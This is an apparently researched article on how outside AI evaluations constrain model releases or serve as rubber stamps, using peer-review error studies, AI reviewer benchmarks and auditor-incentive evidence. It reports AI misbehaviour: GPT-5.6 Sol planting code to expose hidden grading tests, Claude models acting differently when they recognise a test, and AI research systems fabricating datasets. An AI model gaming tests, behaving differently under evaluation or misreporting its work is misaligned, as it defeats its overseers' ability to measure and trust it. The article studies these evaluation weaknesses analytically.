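# Third-party AI evaluations: when they constrain deployment and when they are a rubber stamp

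## What outside AI evaluations are and when one is only a formality

In a third-party AI evaluation, an outside organisation (the third-party evaluator) examines an AI model or the safety claims made by the company that built it (the developer). The developer makes the release decision, which covers whether to deploy the model, inside the company or to the public, and on what conditions. Evaluators mostly look for ways a model could contribute to serious harm, such as help with biological weapons or cyberattacks, or a tendency to act against its developer's intentions without anyone noticing.

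Third-party AI evaluation is a young practice that was slow to catch on. METR, a nonprofit that studies whether developers are on track to lose control of their AI agents, tested OpenAI's GPT-4 and Anthropic's Claude in early 2023. *AI companies aren't really using external evaluators*, a blog post of May 2024, reported that METR seemed to have had no special access to unreleased models since the first half of 2023. Rumman Chowdhury of Humane Intelligence told a workshop that autumn that AI companies "write their own tests and they grade themselves", according to Stanford HAI's *Strengthening AI Accountability Through Better Third Party Evaluations* (2024). Two years later, California and dozens of countries wanted to make AI audits mandatory, according to LAist's *‘Evaluators’ are supposed to keep AI from killing us all. No pressure* (2026).

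An evaluation is a formality, or rubber stamp, if it would have had the same effect on the release decision whatever the evaluator found. More evaluations therefore do not necessarily mean more control over what developers release. Nobody directly observes what the developer would have done after bad news. A favourable report followed by a release is consistent with both a working check on a safe model and a rubber stamp, so the outcome of a single case rarely shows which it was. Telling them apart requires looking at how the people involved set up the evaluation.

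### The kinds of evaluation and who does them

Pre-deployment evaluation means testing a model before its public release. Two government bodies, the UK AI Security Institute and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation, do this, as do private organisations such as METR and Apollo Research. METR has concentrated on what AI agents can do on a computer. Apollo Research works on scheming, in which a model covertly subverts its developer to pursue unintended goals.

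The AI Security Institute's *Early lessons from evaluating frontier AI systems*, written before February 2025, describes roughly how long such testing takes. The institute planned to start with automated tests, which take a few days to run, or one to two weeks including quality checks and reporting. If those raised concerns, staff would spend another week or two manually adjusting prompts and tools to get the most out of the model and devising new attacks on its safeguards. In the most serious cases, the institute expected subject experts to probe the model for several weeks, sometimes with trials measuring how much it helps people with a dangerous task. The institute also thought the science was "too nascent" for an outside evaluation to certify a model as safe.

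The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body of large AI developers, distinguishes three purposes for outside evaluations in *Third-Party Assessments* (2025): confirming that the developer's own tests were sound, testing the same safety claims by other methods, and supplying expertise or staff that the developer lacks. The purpose matters when judging an evaluation. An outside biologist who builds a test because the developer employs no biologist may do valuable work, but is acting more as a contractor than as a check on the developer.

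An evaluator can also review the developer's own risk report, a written argument that the dangers from its models are acceptably low. The evaluator mainly reads, asks questions and criticises the reasoning. Anthropic gave METR an unredacted copy of its report on sabotage risks from Claude Opus 4.6. METR (2026) agreed that the risk of catastrophe was very low but called several supporting claims weak. It added that it would have been less confident if the model had not already been in public use for weeks without a major incident. Using that evidence was sensible, but it also means the review came too late to affect the original release.

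Reviews of this kind vary a lot in depth, even for a single document. METR wrote two reviews of Anthropic's August 2026 risk report. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) relied only on Anthropic's internal report for their *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, which they called relatively lightweight. For the *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (METR, 2026), METR staff also saw extensive non-public data. They accepted that catastrophic risk had been low, but judged it plausible that the mid-July models had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold.

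In embedded evaluation, the evaluator's staff work inside the developer, with access to its internal systems and people. Anthropic announced in October 2026 that it had begun giving a METR team employee-like access, and OpenAI signed agreements with four outside assessors the following month. Mowshowitz (2026) argued in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* that OpenAI's terms fell short of what its chief executive had promised.

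Finally, an auditor can check compliance with a rule, whether a law or the developer's own published policy. Financial auditors do this when they compare a balance sheet with accounting rules, but in AI it is the least settled kind of evaluation. Krywko reported in September 2026, in *Can independent AI auditors keep up with frontier AI development?*, that no standard exists for a rigorous AI audit. Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, explains part of the difficulty: developers do not make structured, standardised safety claims that an auditor could cleanly verify or refute, and researchers have no agreed way to measure whether a model might try to undermine human control. An AI auditor therefore often has to work out what the developer is claiming before checking it.

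### One engagement from contract to report

METR's evaluation of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol is a good example of a pre-deployment evaluation because METR described the terms as well as the results. The work began with a standard non-disclosure agreement. According to METR's *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control*, METR accepts no compensation for such work, although developers give it access to their models and free use of them.

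According to METR's (2026) summary of the engagement, OpenAI then provided the final checkpoint (the finished version of the model, shortly before release) and a "railfree" version, whose name suggests it lacked the usual safeguards. METR could also read the model's raw chain of thought, the reasoning text it produces before answering. The remaining material was a technical setup guide and OpenAI's updated answers to a questionnaire about risk.

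METR tried to measure GPT-5.6 Sol's time horizon, meaning the length of task, in hours of skilled human work, that the model completes half the time. The model cheated more often than any public model METR had tested with the same setup. In some tasks, it planted code in its intermediate submissions to reveal the hidden tests that would grade it. The time horizon was about 11.3 hours if METR counted the cheating as failure and more than 270 hours if it counted the cheating as success. Excluding those attempts gave 71 hours, with a 95% confidence interval from 13 to 11,400 hours. METR considered none of these a robust measurement.

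METR's independent test was inconclusive, so it relied on other benchmark scores, which OpenAI had shared, and the long-term trend in AI progress. From these it concluded that the model was not far beyond its rivals. It therefore judged that the model could not fully automate AI research and did not meet the "Critical" threshold for self-improvement in OpenAI's safety policy. This verdict depended heavily on numbers from the company under review. METR was open about this, so readers can give the verdict less weight.

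OpenAI's legal and communications staff had to approve METR's text before publication. METR had an informal understanding that they would check only for confidential material, and it reports that it changed no conclusion at their request. But OpenAI would have had the legal right to block any conclusion about risk that depended on non-public information, so METR warned readers not to treat the evaluation as "robust formal oversight". The summary appeared on 26 June 2026. On 9 July, OpenAI published its *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026), which describes the model's tests and safeguards and reports OpenAI's own finding that the model did not reach the "High" threshold for self-improvement. METR's summary gives no verdict on "High", which is the lower of the two thresholds.

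Anthropic's arrangements with METR have been similar. For Claude Opus 5.5, released in September 2026, METR had ten business days of access and used five tasks. METR drafted a summary, Anthropic reviewed and edited it, and METR signed off on the final version. In the summary, METR (2026) stated that the work was not meant to verify compliance with any specific threshold in Anthropic's policies and did not assess alignment, meaning whether the model pursues the goals its developer intended.

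Much of that detail did not reach the public. Anthropic's launch announcement, *Introducing Claude Opus 5.5* (2026), has one sentence on the subject, which states that external evaluators including METR tested the model before release. The summary of Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for the model states, in discussing its research abilities, that external testing "produced findings consistent with this determination". Both statements are accurate, but the quoted phrase could describe either an evaluator that tried hard to refute the determination and failed, or a test that had little power to refute it.

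### Where the idea of an empty check comes from

Sociologists studied this problem long before anyone tested AI models. In "Institutionalized Organizations: Formal Structure as Myth and Ceremony" (1977), John Meyer and Brian Rowan started from researchers' repeated observations that daily work in organisations had little to do with formal structures such as departments, plans and procedures. These observations conflicted with the standard theory that organisations adopt such structures because they coordinate work efficiently.

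Meyer and Rowan proposed that organisations often adopt a structure because society regards it as proper. A school or hospital with the expected offices and procedures looks legitimate, which brings it money, staff and protection from criticism, whether or not the procedures improve teaching or care. When the procedures would interfere with the work, the organisation keeps them for show and does the work separately, which Meyer and Rowan called decoupling. Serious inspection could expose the gap between procedures and practice, so these organisations tend to keep inspection rare and ceremonial. This can happen without anyone lying, because people inside and outside the organisation assume good faith and do not ask whether the procedures work.

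Michael Power, a professor of accounting at the London School of Economics, applied related ideas to auditing in *The Audit Society* (1997). In the 1980s and 1990s, auditing in Britain spread from company accounts to hospitals, universities and much else. Power observed that auditors in these new fields often examined an organisation's control systems, including its policies and records, instead of the activity those systems were meant to govern. Such audits could reassure the public without revealing much about the activity itself. He also described a failure opposite to decoupling, in which people reshape their work around whatever an auditor can count. Cotra has a similar worry about AI benchmarks, that it is hard to tell whether training has made a model safer or has taught it to do well on the safety tests.

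These works explain why empty checks arise and persist, but they do not measure how common such checks are or give a procedure for deciding whether a particular evaluation is one. Breaking what a check does into steps helps with that decision.

### Four conditions for constraint

If a model has a serious flaw, an outside evaluation can constrain its release only if four requirements are met. The evaluator must have access to the system, records or behaviour in which the flaw shows. The evaluator must find the flaw. The evaluator must report it to the people who decide on the release, or to others who can put pressure on them. And the report must change the decision, by delaying the release, stopping it or altering its conditions.

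Each step depends on the ones before it, so the chance of constraint is a product of conditional probabilities:

P(constraint, given a flaw) = P(can see it) × P(finds it, if able to see it) × P(reports it, if found) × P(decision changes, if reported)

Each probability is conditional on the earlier steps having succeeded, so the formula holds even if the steps are not independent. In an invented example, an evaluator has a 0.8 chance of access to the relevant evidence, a 0.3 chance of then finding the flaw, and a 0.7 chance of reporting it, and the developer has a 0.5 chance of acting on the report. The product is 0.8 × 0.3 × 0.7 × 0.5 = 0.084, so the developer would act on only about one flaw in twelve, even though none of the four probabilities looks very low by itself.

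Some improvements help more than others. With the same invented figures, perfect access raises the result only from 0.084 to 0.105, while doubling the chance of detection raises it to 0.168. Even perfect detection would give just 0.28, because the other three steps still lose most cases. If any factor is zero, the result is zero, however good the rest of the work is. Apollo Research makes a similar point about embedded evaluation in *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026), warning that such arrangements "may not amount to much" if evaluators lack access or resources, or if their findings carry little weight in decisions.

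The four probabilities are specific to a particular flaw, so one evaluation can be a real check on one danger and a formality for another. METR's tests of Claude Opus 5.5 might have revealed an unexpected jump in research ability, but they could hardly have revealed a flaw in the model's alignment, which METR had not set out to assess. The timing of a test also affects which dangers it can check. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) points out that some of the worst risks may arise while a developer is using a model internally, long before release, and that many depend on the developer's monitoring and procedures as much as on the model. An evaluator who receives only the final checkpoint cannot examine that internal use or those safeguards.

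The formula leaves out deterrence and false alarms. A developer that expects competent scrutiny may fix a flaw before the evaluator arrives, and the AI Security Institute describes independent evaluations as a critical part of giving developers an incentive to improve safety. An evaluator who objected to every model would "find" every flaw, but developers would soon learn to ignore the objections, which would drive the formula's last factor towards zero.

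### Peer review as a comparison

To put realistic numbers on these steps, we need a check that researchers have studied closely. Scientific peer review, in which a journal consults outside experts before deciding whether to publish a manuscript, is the best candidate, partly because experimenters have planted errors in papers and counted how many the reviewers caught.

AI evaluators and journal reviewers are both outside experts with limited time, who work largely from material that the party under review has chosen and prepared. For its evaluation of Claude Mythos 5.1 in September 2026, METR (2026) drew mainly on information from Anthropic, including scores on 212 benchmarks, answers to a questionnaire and an interview with a member of staff. It also ran a small number of its own tests over ten business days. A journal reviewer similarly relies on the manuscript and its tables. Reviewers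 seldom learn what they missed, because most errors in published papers never come to light. Without that feedback, it is hard for them to improve or even to know how good they are. AI evaluators have much the same problem, although a public incident sometimes reveals a gap in their work.

AI evaluation also differs from journal review, and some of the differences favour the AI evaluator, who can run experiments. A journal reviewer usually cannot repeat the study, whereas METR could give GPT-5.6 Sol tasks and observe it cheating.

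Other differences make the evaluator's position weaker. A reviewer advises an editor, who makes the decision and has no stake in the paper, while an AI evaluator reports to the developer, which makes the decision itself and wants to release its product. Reviewers also lose little by offending one author in a large field, while evaluators depend on a handful of developers for access. Of the fifteen model evaluations METR lists up to September 2026, twelve were partnerships with developers, and all twelve were of models from OpenAI or Anthropic.

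The last difference from peer review is that an AI model, unlike a manuscript, may recognise a test and behave differently because of it. This ability is known as evaluation awareness. Anthropic's system card for Claude Mythos 5.2 describes an examination of the model's internal activity during automated behaviour tests. In 43% of the transcripts, a judge model found signs that awareness of being in a test had shaped a concrete choice. The figure for Claude Opus 5.5 was 36%. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) highlights the 43% figure and notes that Anthropic gave little or no estimate of how far the awareness changed the model's behaviour, or in which direction. An evaluator may therefore have full access to a model, test it carefully, and still not know whether it will behave the same way with users.

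## How many planted errors peer reviewers miss

In a planted-error experiment, researchers put known errors in a manuscript, send it to reviewers, and count how many each reviewer reports. In the largest of these experiments, at medical journals around 2000, the average reviewer found roughly a quarter to a third of the serious errors.

### Experiments at medical journals

In a randomised trial published in 1998, Godlee et al. added eight weaknesses to a paper that a journal had already accepted, then sent it to 420 reviewers. The 221 reports they received commented on an average of two of the eight.

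The trial mainly tested whether anonymity affects the quality of reviews. Some reviewers received the paper without its authors' names, and some had to sign their reports. Neither change significantly affected the number of weaknesses they found, and every group averaged between 1.7 and 2.1. One group did not know it was in a study and performed much like the rest, so being observed probably did not change how the reviewers behaved. Hiding the authors' names may have changed reviewers' recommendations, even though it did not significantly improve their ability to find errors. Reviewers who were not given the names had about half the odds of recommending rejection (odds ratio 95% confidence interval, 0.3 to 1.0).

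For *Who Reviews the Reviewers?* (1998), William Baxt and colleagues invented a manuscript about a placebo-controlled trial in which the drug propranolol relieved migraine, and put 10 major and 13 minor errors in it. *Annals of Emergency Medicine* sent it to all of its reviewers and received 203 reviews. The reviewers missed two thirds of the major errors, and 68% did not realise that the results did not support the conclusions. This is worse than missing a technical error, because checking whether the conclusions follow from the results is a large part of what editors want from a reviewer.

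The biggest experiment involved 607 reviewers at the *BMJ*. Each was due to receive the same three papers over several months, each with nine major and five minor errors of method. According to *Keep calm and carry on*, between 418 and 522 reviewers took part for each paper. *What errors do peer reviewers detect* (Schroter, Black and colleagues, 2008) reported that reviewers found an average of 2.58 of the nine major errors in the first paper, 2.71 in the second and 3.0 in the third.

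In all three papers, the reviewers most often caught biased randomisation, a faulty way of assigning patients to treatments that can make a treatment look better than it is. Courses on clinical trials routinely cover this error. The reviewers were particularly likely to miss errors about the study's context.

The *BMJ* experiment also tested training. The researchers randomly assigned reviewers to a workshop, a self-taught package or no training. *Effects of training on quality of peer review* (Schroter, Black and colleagues, 2004) reports that on the next paper, the two trained groups identified an average of 3.14 and 2.96 major errors, against 2.13 for the untrained group. Trained reviewers therefore found about one more error in nine, but still missed about two thirds. Six months later, the researchers could no longer detect any benefit. *Impact of interventions to improve the quality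 of peer review*, a meta-analysis of this trial and three others with 616 reviewers in total, found that training, feedback and mentoring had no effect on the quality of reports. Results varied between the trials and the confidence interval was wide, so a modest benefit remains possible.

The limited evidence on real deficiencies does not suggest that reviewers catch them more often than planted errors, though planted errors may be unusually hard to spot or unlike the mistakes scientists make. *Four Proposals to Help Improve the Medical Research Literature* cites a study of real randomised trials in which peer reviewers identified only a fifth of the reporting deficiencies.

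### Do reviewers stop once they have seen enough?

The *BMJ* sent a paper with eight planted errors to reviewers including Trisha Greenhalgh, a professor of primary care at Oxford. In a letter to *Times Higher Education*, she recalled listing three fatal flaws and telling the journal that the paper would probably never be publishable. She had offered to look more closely if the editors wanted a fuller list, but they never asked for one. An experimenter counting errors would credit her with finding three at most, although she had given the journal enough reason to reject the paper. She was sure that many other reviewers would have done the same.

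This objection is reasonable, and the data allow a partial test of it. A reviewer who decides a paper is hopeless can stop early, but one who asks for revisions has good reason to list what needs fixing. If stopping early explained the low detection rates, reviewers who recommended rejection should have listed fewer errors than the others.

Reviewers who recommended rejection found more of the planted errors, presumably because finding errors led them to reject. In the migraine experiment, the 117 reviewers who recommended rejection identified 39% of the major errors, the 67 who asked for revisions identified 30%, and the 15 who recommended acceptance identified 17%. The *BMJ* reviewers showed the same pattern. More than 60% of those who rejected a paper had identified the biased randomisation, compared with fewer than 40% of those who did not reject it.

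The most informative results come from the 82 reviewers who recommended accepting the migraine paper, either as it stood or after revision, because Greenhalgh's explanation does not apply to them. On average, they found only about 27% of the major errors.

The objection has some merit for reviewers who recommended rejection, because they may have noticed more than they wrote down. In the migraine experiment, 68% of reviewers did not point out that the conclusions were unsupported, but only about 41% did not recommend rejection, so at least a quarter of the reviewers recommended rejection without mentioning the paper's most basic problem. Some of them may have seen it and thought they had already given enough reasons to reject the paper.

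These reviewers did their job for an editor who only needs a verdict. The error counts matter more when someone has to fix the problems, or when one missed problem could do serious harm.

### When there is only one flaw

Reviewers can reject a bad paper even when each of them misses most of its errors, because every error is another chance to become suspicious. At the *BMJ* rate of 2.58 out of nine major errors, a reviewer has about a 29% chance of finding any particular one. If those chances were independent, about 95% of reviewers would find at least one error. The true figure is probably lower because reviewers vary so much, but the effect helps explain why 76% of the *BMJ* reviewers recommended rejecting the second paper even without training.

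An otherwise sound paper with one serious error has no such protection. In *Use and Effects of LLMs in Peer Review*, Kim, Deng and colleagues (2026) mention an experiment at a major machine-learning conference in which only one of 79 human reviews identified an inserted flaw. The original account is in the extended version of a survey of peer review by Nihar Shah, a Carnegie Mellon computer scientist who also co-authored the 2026 paper.

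Shah's slides for a session at the NeurIPS conference, *The Role of AI in Scientific Peer Review* (2025), describe the study's design. The researchers wrote a paper and made three variants, each with one major error in a claimed key contribution. The errors were in the main text, so reviewers could find them without reading an appendix. The programme chairs cooperated, and the 79 reviews came from the conference's real review process sometime between 2022 and 2024.

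One in 79 is about 1.3%, far below any detection rate in the medical experiments. This is not a reliable estimate for machine-learning papers in general, because the many reviews covered only three errors, all in versions of the same paper, and these may have been unusually hard to spot. Shah's slides list generalisability as an important limitation. The experiment is still a reason not to assume that reviewers who reliably reject terrible papers will also notice an isolated flaw in a good one.

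Reviewers' confidence doesn't help much in picking out good reviews. Kim and colleagues note that Shah found no correlation between how confident or expert reviewers said they were and the quality of their reviews, which he judged by criteria such as whether they contained false or unsupported claims.

### How much another reviewer adds

Journals rarely rely on one reviewer, so the detection rate of the whole panel matters more than that of any member. Suppose each reviewer finds a given error with probability p, and reviewers work independently. The chance that at least one of n reviewers finds it is

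P(found) = 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

For the first *BMJ* paper, p is 2.58/9, or 0.287. The probability that three reviewers would all miss an error is 0.713³, or 0.363, so together they would catch about 64% of the major errors, more than twice as many as one reviewer. Ten reviewers would catch 97%.

This calculation assumes that all nine errors are equally hard to find. If some are easier than others, additional reviewers spend much of their effort finding the easy ones again. In each of the table's three invented cases, a single reviewer finds an average of 2.58 of the nine errors. In the middle case, each reviewer has a 60% chance of finding each of three easy errors and a 13% chance of finding each of six hard ones. In the last case, the chance is 86% for each of the three easy errors and zero for the rest.

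| Number of reviewers | All errors equally hard | Three easy, six hard | Three easy, six invisible |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 29% | 29% | 29% |
| 2 | 49% | 44% | 33% |
| 3 | 64% | 54% | 33% |
| 5 | 82% | 66% | 33% |
| 10 | 97% | 83% | 33% |

For a given average detection rate, reviewers catch the most errors in the equal case. Any shared blind spot lowers the total, and if nobody in the pool can see a certain kind of error, adding reviewers from the same pool does not help catch it. Biased randomisation was prominent among the errors that *BMJ* reviewers caught, which suggests that the real situation is closer to the middle column than to the first.

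Differences in skill between reviewers matter less than whether they miss the same errors. Skill varied widely in the *BMJ* experiment. The number of errors each reviewer found in the first paper had a standard deviation of 1.9, whereas it would have been at most about 1.4 if all reviewers had been equally good and had found each error independently. But if an editor picks reviewers at random, a mixture of strong and weak ones finds as many errors on average as a uniform group with the same mean detection rate for each error. Reviewers are likely to miss the same errors if they have the same training or discuss the paper before forming their own views.

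### AI reviewers

Much of the recent work on planted errors has tested AI systems as reviewers. These experiments are much cheaper than asking hundreds of scientists to review papers, so researchers can vary the reviewer, the instructions and the errors in ways that were never practical with people.

Detection rates have risen, although differences between the tests make the trend hard to measure. In *ReviewerGPT?*, Liu and Shah (2023) gave GPT-4 thirteen short computer science papers with one planted error each, and it found seven. Shah also tried GPT-4 on the three errors from the conference experiment. It consistently found one, found another only sometimes and with steering, and never found the third. This performance was weak, but arguably better than that of the 79 human reviews.

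By mid-2026, the best AI review systems were finding most planted errors. Nguyen, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarking Agentic Review Systems*, inserted errors into papers from eight fields, including econometrics and genomics. The best combination, GPT-5.5 working through each paper passage by passage while keeping a running summary, caught 71.6%. Litvak (2026), in *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?*, planted 100 errors in ten psychology papers. The best system, again GPT-5.5, caught 71 and the worst caught 30. These systems date from the first half of 2026 or earlier, so current ones probably do better.

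These scores depend heavily on how the experimenters chose the errors. The models found practically all the errors in Litvak's first set, so he had to devise harder ones. For *FLAWS*, Xi, Rao and colleagues (2025) had two AI models insert errors that would invalidate a central claim of a machine-learning paper. They then discarded any error that the model that wrote it could later detect. After this and the other filters, 39% of the errors from Gemini 2.5 Pro and 7% of those from GPT-5 remained. The final benchmark had 713 papers with one error each. GPT-5 did best, locating 39.1% of the errors with ten guesses per paper.

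GPT-5 scored 39% and GPT-5.5 scored 71% on errors that had survived such a filter, so these scores do not show that GPT-5 was a worse reviewer than the *BMJ*'s reviewers or that GPT-5.5 is more than twice as good as them. Comparisons between reviewers who face the same errors are much safer.

In *Auditing AI peer reviewers* (2026), Zubeldia, Bolliet and colleagues planted 357 errors in 15 astrophysics and 15 machine-learning papers and tested how many of them twelve AI reviewers found. The errors involved mathematics, numbers, citations or general problems such as contradictions, and ranged from subtle to blatant. The highest detection rate was 70.6% in astrophysics and 81.1% in machine learning. Two small models trained specifically to review papers or detect errors in them found less than 3% in either field.

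A review from one of those small models would have looked like a real one but been almost worthless as a check.

Instructions mattered nearly as much as the choice of model. Zubeldia and colleagues tested Claude Code, an AI agent that can run programs and look up papers, on astrophysics papers. Given a one-sentence request for a referee report, it read the papers, wrote its reports and found 28.8% of the errors. Given detailed instructions about what to check and how, it found 61.0%. This time it wrote and ran 21 Python scripts to test the papers' claims, which it had also been free to do after the shorter request. Alharbi (2026), in *Do large language models scrutinise what they review?*, found a smaller effect in two older models. They caught 12.1% of 145 planted errors when simply asked for a review, and 22.2% when one added sentence told them to verify what they read.

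Even with detailed instructions, Claude Code never downloaded the papers cited in the astrophysics manuscripts to check whether they supported the claims, although it could have. Zubeldia's team also built their own reviewer, Skepthical, which has to retrieve and read cited papers. It caught 46.7% of the citation errors in astrophysics, while no other system caught more than 26.7%. Skepthical had no such advantage in machine learning, apparently because the models had memorised enough of that literature to recognise many of the errors.

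#### Pooling AI reviewers

The benchmarks also show that a panel catches fewer errors when its members share blind spots. In Litvak's experiment, all the systems together caught 93 of the 100 errors, 22 more than the best one alone. This substantial gain was inexpensive, since a review by one of the leading general-purpose models cost well under a dollar per paper. But if the eleven systems on his leaderboard had missed errors independently, the chance of all of them missing a given error would have been about 1 in 6,500, and he should have expected them to catch all 100.

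Nguyen and colleagues got a similar result. Six models using the same review software caught 83.3% of the errors between them. If their misses had been independent, the six would have caught over 99%, and the two strongest alone would have caught 91%.

The seven errors that every system missed in Litvak's experiment were all omissions, where he had deleted something from the paper instead of inserting a mistake. A missing paragraph is harder to notice than a wrong number, which is visible on the page. From one paper, he removed the disclosures about preregistration (filing a public plan before collecting data) and the statement that the authors had reported all their measures and exclusions. Without these, a reader cannot rule out that the authors tried many analyses and published the one that worked. A careful reviewer would ask about this, but none of the systems did.

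Reviewers who work in different ways overlap less in the errors they catch. Zubeldia and colleagues measured how much pairs of systems agreed on which astrophysics errors they caught, from 0 (no more than chance) to 1 (identical results). Skepthical and Claude Code with detailed instructions scored 0.27 overall and about 0.04 on errors in numbers and citations. Both were among the best systems in the test, so each was a useful addition to the other. Claude Code agreed more closely, at 0.48, with a group of models that had the same detailed instructions but no tools.

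The same benchmark offers a limited check on whether a glaring error distracts from a subtle one. Each altered paper had four errors of randomly varied severity. The AI reviewers found 47% of errors when the worst of the other three was subtle, 50% when it was clear and 45% when it was blatant. These differences are small enough to be chance. The researchers could not afford the single-error copies needed to test whether errors in the same paper interfere with each other at all.

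#### False alarms

Detection rates mean little without a measure of false alarms, which Litvak did not have. GPT-5.5 made 512 comments on his ten papers and caught 71 errors, but he did not check how many of the other comments were correct. Some presumably were, since the original papers had their own flaws, but a scientist would have to read about 50 comments per paper to find out. When Nguyen and colleagues opened their system to the public, users gave its comments 1.44 positive votes for every negative one and complained mostly about false positives and trivial points.

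Zubeldia and colleagues measured false alarms by running every reviewer on unaltered copies of the same papers. For most systems, fewer than 10% of the objections were clearly false. The share of sound papers that drew an objection would be more useful to someone deciding whether to trust a verdict. Mathematical objections were less reliable, and in the machine-learning papers 67% of those from the leading systems were false. To decide which objections were false, the researchers used Skepthical's own mathematics module for mathematical objections, Python calculations for numerical ones and panels of AI models for the rest. No person checked these judgements. For one paper, one of the researchers checked the separate decisions about which planted errors each reviewer had found, and agreed with the AI panel in 127 of 132 cases.

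Giving Claude Code the detailed instructions raised its detection rate on the astrophysics papers by 32 percentage points and cut the share of false objections from 7.4% to 3.5%. A much shorter list of things to check achieved most of the gain in detection but raised the share of false objections to 16.7%.

### From manuscripts to AI models

The closest equivalent to a journal reviewer in AI evaluation is someone who reads a developer's risk report and criticises the argument. The medical experiments are a sensible starting point for judging how many errors such a reader will miss. Without evidence to the contrary, a developer or regulator should expect one competent reader to miss more than half of the serious errors, and should not treat a signature or a confident tone as evidence of a thorough reading. A short training course is unlikely to help the reader catch many more.

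The experiment with 79 reviews may be the better guide to a particularly worrying case, a model that generally behaves well but has one dangerous flaw. An evaluator who has found nothing else wrong has little reason to suspect the flaw.

Omissions are also likely to be a problem for AI evaluators who work from documents, since the developer decides what goes into them. A risk report can leave out a failed test and still contain no false sentences. Research on AI systems that run experiments and write papers about them suggests how much the underlying records can help. Shah and two colleagues found that two such systems had made up datasets and reported the results as if they came from the standard ones. *Winning Reviews, Losing Discovery?* (2026) cites a related test by Luo and colleagues, in which auditors judged whether papers by such systems concealed a methodological failure. The auditors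 were right 53.7% of the time with only the manuscript and 81.5% with records of how the system had done the work. Half of the cases were sound, so guessing would have scored 50%. If AI evaluations are similar, an evaluator who sees only a polished report may do little better than chance at detecting flaws that the report doesn't reveal.

Records help only if someone examines them. Claude Code, for example, had access to the cited papers but did not use that access. An agreement that requires an evaluator to check a sample of the raw test results is therefore stronger than one that only allows the evaluator to look at them.

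The calculation for several peer reviewers also applies to AI evaluators. Two organisations given the same version of a model, the same documents and the same few days will probably miss many of the same flaws. A developer that can afford a second evaluator should look for one with different methods, and ideally different information, even if it is somewhat less skilled than the best alternative.

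The percentages are much less useful for evaluators who test a model directly. A planted error is already in the manuscript, but an evaluator has to make a model's flaw appear before recognising it, and the flaw may appear only in response to rare requests or after hours of autonomous work. The medical and psychology experiments also imitated carelessness or incompetence rather than deliberate concealment, and a model that can recognise a test might hide a great deal.

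On the other hand, AI evaluators can repeat and vary their tests, and they are often specialists whose employers pay them for the work, unlike most journal reviewers. To learn whether these advantages outweigh the difficulties, researchers have to plant flaws in AI models and see whether evaluators find them, because evidence from peer review alone is not enough.

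## Choosing and paying the evaluator

Most professional auditors are chosen and paid by the organisation they audit, which can hire someone else next time. Journal reviewers, by contrast, answer to an editor and are usually unpaid. An auditor who depends on the client for work can drift towards the client's view without taking a bribe or consciously deciding to distort the findings.

An auditor who writes a harsh report may lose years of fees from that client and put off others. If clients can shop around, lenient auditors also win more of the work, so auditing as a whole can become more lenient even if no individual auditor changes. Familiarity can also make auditors lenient, because after years with a client's staff they tend to accept the staff's explanations and see ambiguous cases their way. Max Bazerman, who studies decision-making, and his colleagues argued that auditors who are deeply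 involved in their clients' interests cannot be impartial even if they try.

The commercial part is simple enough to write down. An auditor who thought only about money would gain from leniency whenever

p × V > q × L

Here p is how much an honest adverse report raises the chance of losing the client, V is the value of that client's future business, q is the chance that someone exposes a lenient report, and L is what the auditor then loses. In an invented example, an adverse report adds 30 percentage points to the risk of losing a client worth $1 million, an expected cost of $300,000. A lenient report has a 2% chance of exposure, which would cost the auditor $5 million, so its expected cost is $100,000 and the auditor is better off being lenient. Taking the choice of auditor away from the client lowers p, and checking a sample of the auditor's work raises q.

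### The pollution auditors of Gujarat

The best evidence that such changes work is an experiment in the Indian state of Gujarat, which Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013) describe in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*. Since 1996, Gujarat's High Court has required highly polluting plants to submit a yearly environmental audit. An auditor visits for about a day in each of three seasons, measures the pollution, and reports to both the plant and the state regulator.

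The formal safeguards were strict. The regulator had to recertify audit teams every two years and could bar dishonest auditors from the market. No team could audit more than 15 plants a year, and no firm could audit the same plant for more than three years in a row. But plants hired and paid their own auditors. Plants in the study's comparison group paid about 24,000 rupees per audit on average, and people in the industry said a report could be bought for as little as 10,000. An honest audit of a typical textile plant, the most common kind in the study, cost about 40,000, so many auditors cannot have been taking all the measurements. The regulator thought the reports were useless for enforcement and barely reviewed them. Because the regulator did not follow up on the reports, industry went to court to have the audit requirement abolished, but it lost.

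The researchers worked with the regulator to test a different arrangement. They randomly assigned 233 of 473 plants around the cities of Ahmedabad and Surat to the new arrangement for the 2009 and 2010 audits, and left the other 240 with the old one.

| | Usual arrangement | New arrangement |
|---|---|---|
| Who chooses the auditor | The plant | The researchers, at random |
| Who pays | The plant | A central fund |
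| Fee per audit | About 24,000 rupees on average | 45,000 rupees, fixed in advance |
| Back-checks | None that auditors knew about | A random 20% of readings |
| Pay for accuracy | None | Second year only |

For a back-check, technical staff from an independent engineering college arrived unannounced, usually ten days after the auditor, and measured the same pollutants in the same places. These colleges were certified for a different class of plant, so they did not compete with the auditors they checked. In the second year, auditors' pay depended on how closely their readings matched the back-checks. The least accurate quarter of auditors received 35,000 rupees per audit, the next quarter 40,000, and the most accurate half 52,500. The average fee stayed at 45,000.

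Near the end of the second year, the same colleges also measured pollution at a sample of plants under the usual arrangement, without warning the auditors. In 29% of audits at these plants, the auditor reported a reading within the legal limit when the college's reading was above it. Many of these false readings were just below the limit, presumably because a dirty plant that suddenly looked very clean would have attracted attention.

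Under the new arrangement, the rate of false reports was 23 percentage points lower, a fall of about 80%. Some audit firms worked under both arrangements at once, nine in the first year and fifteen in the second. When the researchers compared each firm's reports under the two arrangements, they still found that firms reported more honestly when someone other than the company being audited chose, paid and checked them. An auditor's reputation for integrity therefore doesn't fully predict how it will act under a particular contract.

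About six months after the last audits, pollution was also 0.21 standard deviations lower on average at plants under the new arrangement, with most of the reduction at the dirtiest plants. This makes sense because those plants had the most to fear from an accurate report. The regulator reserved its harshest penalties, which included cutting off a plant's electricity, for plants far above the limit.

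#### Why nobody knows which part worked

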